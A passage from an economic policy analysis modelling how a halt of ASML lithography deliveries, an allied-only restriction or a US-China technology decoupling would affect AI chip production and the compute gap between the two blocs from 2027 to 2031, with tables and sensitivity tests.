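ITIF's numbers give the argument only modest support. Chinese firms gain $9.1 billion of the $76.7 billion in sales that American firms lose. If they spent the same share of sales on research as American firms do, their research budgets would grow by $1.6 billion a year. Companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan gain most of the sales. But ITIF divides the sales according to current world market shares, which probably understates the Chinese gain because China's government favours domestic suppliers.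 If the US's partners joined the decoupling, their firms would also have to leave China, and Chinese chipmakers would have the whole $151 billion market to themselves, more than five times what they sell now.

The usual reply is that China decided to replace foreign chips long before a full decoupling was being considered, so decoupling would add little to that push. A second reply is that poor yields and memory shortages, rather than a lack of customers, limit Huawei's production. More revenue eases these limits only slowly, while losing foreign tools and servicing makes them worse. Góes and Bekkers provide theoretical support for this side. In their model, China's electronics sector learns less once it can no longer buy Western inputs.

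The two models disagree because each leaves out an effect that the other includes. In ITIF's model, firms fund research with the money they earn but learn nothing from what they buy. In Góes and Bekkers's model, firms learn from what they buy, but a protected home market gives Chinese firms no extra money for research. A simple calculation shows how much depends on which effect is stronger. It assumes that Chinese chipmakers' sales of $28 billion would otherwise grow by 15% a year and that Chinese demand stays at $151 billion.

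| Growth of Chinese chip sales | Years until they match Chinese demand |
|---|---|
| 10% a year, if the loss of tools and ideas dominates | 17.6 |
| 15% a year, without decoupling | 12.0 |
| 25% a year, if the protected market dominates | 7.5 |

The effect of a decoupling on China's chip industry probably differs by product. For mature chips, Chinese companies already have most of the machines and knowledge they need, and a protected market would give them customers. Nexperia's Chinese business found new wafers in under a year once it had no choice. For advanced accelerators, the obstacles are machines, memory and yields, and a decoupling that included Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would probably slow China down for years. A modeller should therefore give the two kinds of chips separate growth rates, because with a single rate, rapid progress in power transistors would look like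 progress in AI chips.

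## The three scenarios compared on one small network

The example below compares the three scenarios on a small network with two blocs and six steps: lithography, logic (the processors), memory, packaging, accelerators and cloud. It covers the five years from January 2027 to December 2031. It combines published estimates with assumptions, and its results are an illustration, not a forecast.

One bloc is China. The other, the US bloc, contains the United States, its chipmaking partners and every other country, since most of them buy accelerators from American companies. Dividing the world into two blocs is crude but tolerable for AI computing. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72% of the computing power acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index in which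 the two countries have about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems.

### How the network works

The unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to this unit by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the H100's number. A newer chip may count as several units. The calculation uses rated speeds, and real performance also depends on memory, networking and software.

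Production follows the fixed-recipe rule described earlier. If $Y_t$ is the number that the US bloc plans to make in year $t$, the number it actually makes is

$$A_t = Y_t \times \min(l_t,\, m_t,\, p_t,\, b_t)$$

where $l_t$, $m_t$, $p_t$ and $b_t$ are the available logic, memory, packaging, and circuit boards and other server parts, each as a share of what the plan requires. Cloud capacity is the number installed a year earlier plus the number obtained during the year:

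$$C_t = C_{t-1} + N_t$$

Logic capacity in a given year depends on the EUV machines in place at the end of the previous year. This one-year delay is slightly shorter than heise online's estimate for a new line. Memory plants follow the same rule, but the example assumes they can use DUV to make up half of any missing EUV capacity. Packaging needs no EUV machines.

The three restrictions all begin on 1 January 2027, with the following settings.

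- **Full halt:** ASML keeps servicing the installed machines.
- **Allied-only restriction:** The list includes Taiwan and South Korea, and DUV remains under present rules.
- **Technology decoupling:** The United States and its partners stop selling China accelerators, memory, software, chipmaking machines and servicing. China stops selling them circuit boards, mature chips and minerals.

The decoupling needs three more assumptions. Accelerators that China can no longer buy go to customers in the US bloc, because makers can sell everything they produce. The US bloc loses 5% of its accelerators to a shortage of Chinese boards and parts in the first year and none afterwards, since Nexperia's customers and suppliers needed up to a year to rearrange a much simpler supply chain. Losing foreign machines and servicing delays China's expansion of high-bandwidth memory by one year.

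### The baseline

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which serves here as the total for the end of 2025. Capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, buyers would add roughly 28 million during 2026, bringing the total to about 45 million. The 28 million may be a little low, because Nvidia alone accounts for an estimated 23 million, and shipments of Google's own AI chips reached 2 million in the third quarter.

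China has about 5 million of the world's 45 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, so the total was about 2 million. Adding a tenth of the world's new capacity in 2026 brings it close to 5 million, or 11% of the world total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also puts China's present share at about 11%, measured by electrical power.

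Epoch AI found that China's share was 15% in May 2025, when it added up the performance of large clusters instead of tracing chips. The share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, because China relies more on weaker chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that its figures for Chinese systems are lower bounds, since China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

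The growth rate is harder to settle. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Five more years at that rate would take the US bloc's annual output from 27 million to 2.6 billion. Epoch AI says spending on AI equipment and buildings is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so growth that fast would strain the whole economy. The example assumes slower growth, with output doubling in 2027 and again in 2028, then growing by 50% a year. The two doublings are close to what Epoch AI expects for Nvidia, whose output would rise from 23 million in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028.

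The starting point for China also comes from Epoch AI. Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, but more than a quarter of its accelerators that year use foreign memory from a stockpile that is about to run out. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Huawei is assumed to get 65% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory that year, so all Chinese makers together would reach about 1.5 million. The example then doubles Chinese output each year, to 6 million in 2030. An optimistic calculation gives Huawei alone 12 to 18 million, so the example's total is half the low end of that range.

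China obtained about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It made around 1 million of them and imported about 2 million, some legally and some through smuggling. The baseline keeps these imports at 2 million a year.

| Baseline, million H100-equivalents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the US bloc | 55 | 110 | 165 | 248 | 371 |
| Of which sold to China | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
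| Made in China | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Installed in the US bloc, end of year | 93 | 201 | 364 | 610 | 979 |
| Installed in China, end of year | 8 | 11.5 | 16.5 | 24.5 | 38.5 |

The remaining inputs are the following.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines at the end of 2026 | 365 | Assumption, with recent ASML sales |
| Planned EUV deliveries | 85 in 2027, then 110 a year | ASML's plans to 2028, then held constant |
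| DUV immersion machines in China | 300, plus 50 a year | Assumption |
| DUV machines that fail each year without servicing | 10% | Assumption |
| Working life of accelerators | More than five years | Assumption |

The working life of AI chips is disputed. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years, and it leaves retirements out of its totals because fast growth makes old chips a small part of the stock. Old chips are also a small part of the US bloc's stock here, since its 2026 capacity is 4% of its planned 2031 capacity.

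### What changes at each step

The allied-only restriction changes nothing in this network, because the baseline is today's trade and every current buyer is on the list. The next table therefore shows only the other two scenarios, with the baseline for each year set at 100.

| Step | Halt, year 1 | Halt, year 3 | Halt, year 5 | Decoupling, year 1 | Decoupling, year 3 | Decoupling, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
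| **US bloc** | | | | | | |
| Lithography (EUV machines) | 81 | 54 | 41 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Logic capacity | 100 | 65 | 47 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Memory capacity | 100 | 83 | 73 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Packaging capacity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New accelerators obtained | 100 | 65 | 47 | 99 | 101 | 101 |
| Cloud (installed accelerators) | 100 | 79 | 61 | 99 | 101 | 101 |
| **China** | | | | | | |
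| Lithography (DUV immersion machines) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 49 | 32 |
| Logic capacity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 39 |
| Memory capacity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Packaging capacity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New accelerators obtained | 100 | 86 | 92 | 33 | 30 | 43 |
| Cloud (installed accelerators) | 100 | 94 | 92 | 75 | 52 | 45 |

In the third year of the halt, the US bloc has enough logic for 65% of the planned accelerators, enough memory for 83% and enough packaging for all of them. It can finish only 65%, so some memory and packaging capacity stands idle. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, packaging 15% and logic 13–14%. A halt would therefore cause a shortage of one of the cheaper components and leave makers of the most expensive one, memory, with unsold stock.

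The first logic losses might be milder than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and memory, not logic, were the bottlenecks in 2025. Any spare logic capacity would absorb part of the first shortfall, which is 19% in 2028.

Cloud capacity falls behind plan more slowly than new accelerator supply because it includes accelerators bought earlier. Under the halt, the US bloc installs 53 million accelerators in 2027, 88 million in 2028 and 106 million in 2029. With the original 40 million, it has 287 million, or 79% of the planned 364 million. Computing power still grows almost 15-fold in five years, helped by better chip designs.

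The existing stock of accelerators provides little protection here because planned capacity more than doubles in each of the first two years. Most of the accelerators planned for 2031 have yet to be made.

China also loses accelerators in a full halt. Its own factories run as before, but American suppliers have fewer accelerators to sell and, by assumption, cut all customers' deliveries by the same percentage.

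A decoupling first affects China at the finished-goods end of the chain. An import ban stops those goods at once, so in 2027 China obtains 1 million accelerators instead of 3 million. The loss of machines matters later, mainly through its effect on memory. At the end of 2031, only 177 of China's 300 immersion machines still work. China's accelerator production falls less than its total logic capacity does, because the example assigns the remaining machines to AI chips first.

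That claim is large but feasible. Ten machines running half the time are enough for about 800,000 accelerators a year, by the earlier estimate. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 910C at roughly 0.77 of an H100, so a million H100-equivalents a year would need about 16 machines. The 6 million that China makes in 2031 after a decoupling would need about 97, leaving 80 for memory, phones and everything else.

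The table also understates China's first-year loss because it counts only accelerators inside the country. Epoch AI notes in its study of smuggling that Chinese companies can generally rent computing power abroad under current US rules. If they rented another 1 million H100-equivalents, a decoupling that included cloud services would cut their usable total in 2027 from 9 million to 6 million, a loss of a third instead of a quarter.

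### Four ways to rank the scenarios

The same runs rank the scenarios differently depending on what the analyst measures. In the next table, the gap between the blocs is the US bloc's installed capacity divided by China's.

| Measure | Baseline | Full halt | Allied-only restriction | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity, end of 2027 | 101 million | No change | No change | 3% lower |
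| World capacity, end of 2031 | 1,017 million | 38% lower | No change | 1% lower |
| Gap between blocs, end of 2027 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Gap between blocs, end of 2031 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 56 |
| Lost sales, first year | – | About €20 billion | None | About $170 billion |
| Lost sales, five years | – | About $1.5 trillion | None | About $665 billion |
| Firms cut off | – | At least six | None | Probably hundreds |

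A decoupling reduces total computing capacity more than the halt does in the first year, but the halt reduces it far more from the second year on. A decoupling mostly moves computing power from one bloc to the other, because the accelerators that China no longer receives are used elsewhere, while the halt prevents accelerators from being made at all.

By the end of 2031, a decoupling more than doubles the US bloc's lead over the Chinese bloc, while a full halt reduces it by a third. A government that wanted to stay ahead of China would therefore choose a very different policy from one that wanted to slow AI computing everywhere.

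Published estimates also put China at a disadvantage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. Dividing the US bloc's 27 million by Huawei's 880,000 also gives 31, though the institute counted the United States alone. Epoch AI used input-output tables to simulate a Taiwan shock and a decoupling, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. China's disadvantage looks much greater in the small network than in Epoch AI's estimate because the network covers only AI accelerators, where China depends most on other countries.

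The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Huawei makes about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, but 3.2% as much memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory. Bandwidth often matters more for running a finished AI model than for training one. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that a different index, of how well chips run AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Another unit would change every number in the gap rows, but not which restriction widens the gap.

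The table measures economic cost as sales that take place in the baseline but not in the scenario. In the first year of a halt, ASML loses sales of 85 EUV machines at about €240 million each. From 2028, the missing accelerators add much more to the cost. If buyers would have spent $1 trillion a year on AI equipment and data centres, the shortfalls of 19%, 35%, 46% and 53% in the last four years add up to about $1.5 trillion. This total excludes ASML's lost sales, because including them would count the machines twice. It also excludes any lost sales of phones and computers.

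The decoupling estimate includes all foreign chip sales to China, about $123 billion a year by ITIF's figures. It also includes $50 billion for the 5% of accelerators that the US bloc can't finish in 2027. The five-year total is too high if sellers find other buyers, as they do for accelerators in this example, and too low if the loss of chips stops Chinese factories.

The ranking is therefore clear for the first year but less clear over five years. If only half of the $1 trillion depended on new accelerators, the halt would cost about $760 billion, close to the figure for the decoupling. Higher prices would also let chipmakers recover some of their lost revenue from buyers.

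**Firms cut off.** A firm is cut off if it can no longer buy something it needs from any permitted supplier. The halt cuts off the six chipmakers named earlier as buyers of EUV machines. A decoupling cuts off many more, though nobody has counted them for AI chips. In Karbevska and colleagues' electric-vehicle network, limiting purchases to 19 close US allies affected 434 companies in just four of those countries.

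The count is a poor measure of damage, because losing TSMC's new machines matters more than losing one supplier of brake parts. It also leaves out firms that keep their supplier but receive less. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In a shortage they could outbid smaller cloud companies, some of which might get almost nothing even though no rule barred them from buying.

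### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed. Results are for the end of 2031 unless the row gives another date.

| Change | Result | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| The halt also stops servicing, and 10% of machines fail each year | World capacity is 51% below baseline instead of 38% | None |
| The allied-only restriction also covers DUV machines and servicing | China's capacity is 29% below baseline, and the gap rises to 36 | It nearly matches the decoupling on total capacity and may match the halt on firms cut off |
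| Half of the banned accelerators still reach China | The gap after a decoupling is 44 instead of 56 | None |
| Chinese retaliation costs the US bloc 25% of its accelerators in 2027 and 10% in 2028 | World capacity at the end of 2028 is 12% below baseline | The decoupling remains worse than the halt on total capacity for a second year |
| A decoupling speeds up Chinese output by a year instead of delaying it | China has 51 million accelerators instead of 17.5 million, and the gap is 19 | A decoupling narrows the gap |
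| Accelerators get first claim on EUV capacity during a halt | The halt costs no AI computing power | The decoupling becomes worse on total capacity |

**Servicing** makes the halt worse without changing its position. It has no effect on an allied-only restriction that covers only EUV.

The allied-only restriction has a considerable effect only if it **includes DUV**. The example assumes that this broader restriction delays Chinese output by a year, as a decoupling does. China then makes 11 million fewer accelerators over five years but can still import some, so its loss builds up slowly. World capacity falls by 1.1%, compared with 1.4% under a decoupling. The broader restriction would cut off SMIC, CXMT and YMTC and, without an exemption, the Chinese plants of SK hynix and Samsung.

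Leakage of accelerators would have to be very large to change the result. To return the gap to its baseline level, smugglers would need to bring about 4 million H100-equivalents into China a year, twice what China now obtains from abroad. Epoch AI's highest estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025 is 1.6 million.

Leaked memory could have a larger effect than leaked accelerators. Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide. Huawei's accelerator output that year would rise from just under 1 million to about 11 million. In the small network, the extra 10 million would more than offset China's losses from a decoupling through the end of 2029. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers such a flow implausible, but the test shows that a decoupling depends more on controlling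 memory than finished accelerators.

**Retaliation** mainly affects timing. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that the United States relies on Chinese circuit boards, often inside products made elsewhere, and could come to depend on Chinese mature chips. If such shortages cut the US bloc's accelerator output by a quarter in 2027 and a tenth in 2028, the bloc would lose nearly 25 million accelerators over the two years. By the end of 2029, the world has already lost 78 million to the halt. Retaliation would have to stop the US bloc's entire output for well over a year to do as much damage.

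**Faster Chinese substitution** reverses the decoupling's effect on the gap. If a protected home market put Chinese makers a year ahead of the baseline from 2028, they would overtake it in 2030, even without imports. World capacity would also end about 2% above baseline. But at the yields assumed earlier, their 2031 output of 24 million would require about 390 immersion machines, and only 177 would still work. China would have to more than double its yields, build its own machines or keep many more of the old ones running. It would also have to expand its memory supply just as quickly.

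**Priority for AI**, the shift of capacity away from phone and computer chips described earlier, changes the results of the halt the most. Suppose accelerators use a fifth of the 365 EUV machines at the end of 2026 and would have used a third of the planned 780, or 260, at the end of 2030. The existing 365 machines could still meet that demand, but only 105 would be left for phones, computers and ordinary memory, down from 292 at the end of 2026. Total AI computing power would then no longer reflect the harm done by the halt.

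The choice of baseline matters more than most of these changes. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of computing power will rise to about 15% by 2031, but in the baseline used here it falls to 4% because purchases from abroad stay at 2 million. Whether they stay at that level depends on American policy. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that proposed rule changes could shrink the performance gap between controlled and freely exportable chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, which would allow each freely exportable chip to be nearly seven times as powerful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

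If China instead bought a tenth of the US bloc's output every year, it would have 123 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2031, and the baseline gap would be 7 rather than 25. A decoupling would still raise the gap to 56, multiplying it by eight instead of two. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the controls, and forecasts a course between the two.

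### Definitions and uncertain inputs

The result for the allied-only restriction is zero because the rule covers only EUV and the list includes all present buyers. As long as both conditions hold, changing the estimates of growth, working life or delay does not affect the result.

The model's assumptions also largely determine the order of events, because a decoupling stops finished goods and a halt stops machines. With a two-year delay instead of one, the halt's effect on world capacity at the end of 2029 would be 8% instead of 21%, still well above the decoupling's 1%. But the halt would then have no effect until the third year.

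A halt narrows the gap because China makes some of its accelerators without EUV and would keep making them as planned. The size of this effect depends on ASML's delivery plans and on who gets the scarce wafers. If ASML had never completed its expansion, a halt would stop fewer deliveries, and the loss of world capacity would be smaller than 38%.

A decoupling widens the gap at first because it cuts off China's imports while Chinese output is still small. Whether the gap stays wide depends on Chinese memory production in 2030 and 2031, which the published estimates cover least. The ratio of 56 is especially sensitive to China's total because that total is so small. If China had 5 million more accelerators than the example assumes, either because it produced more or because today's count misses some, the ratio would fall to 44 with no change in the US bloc's capacity.
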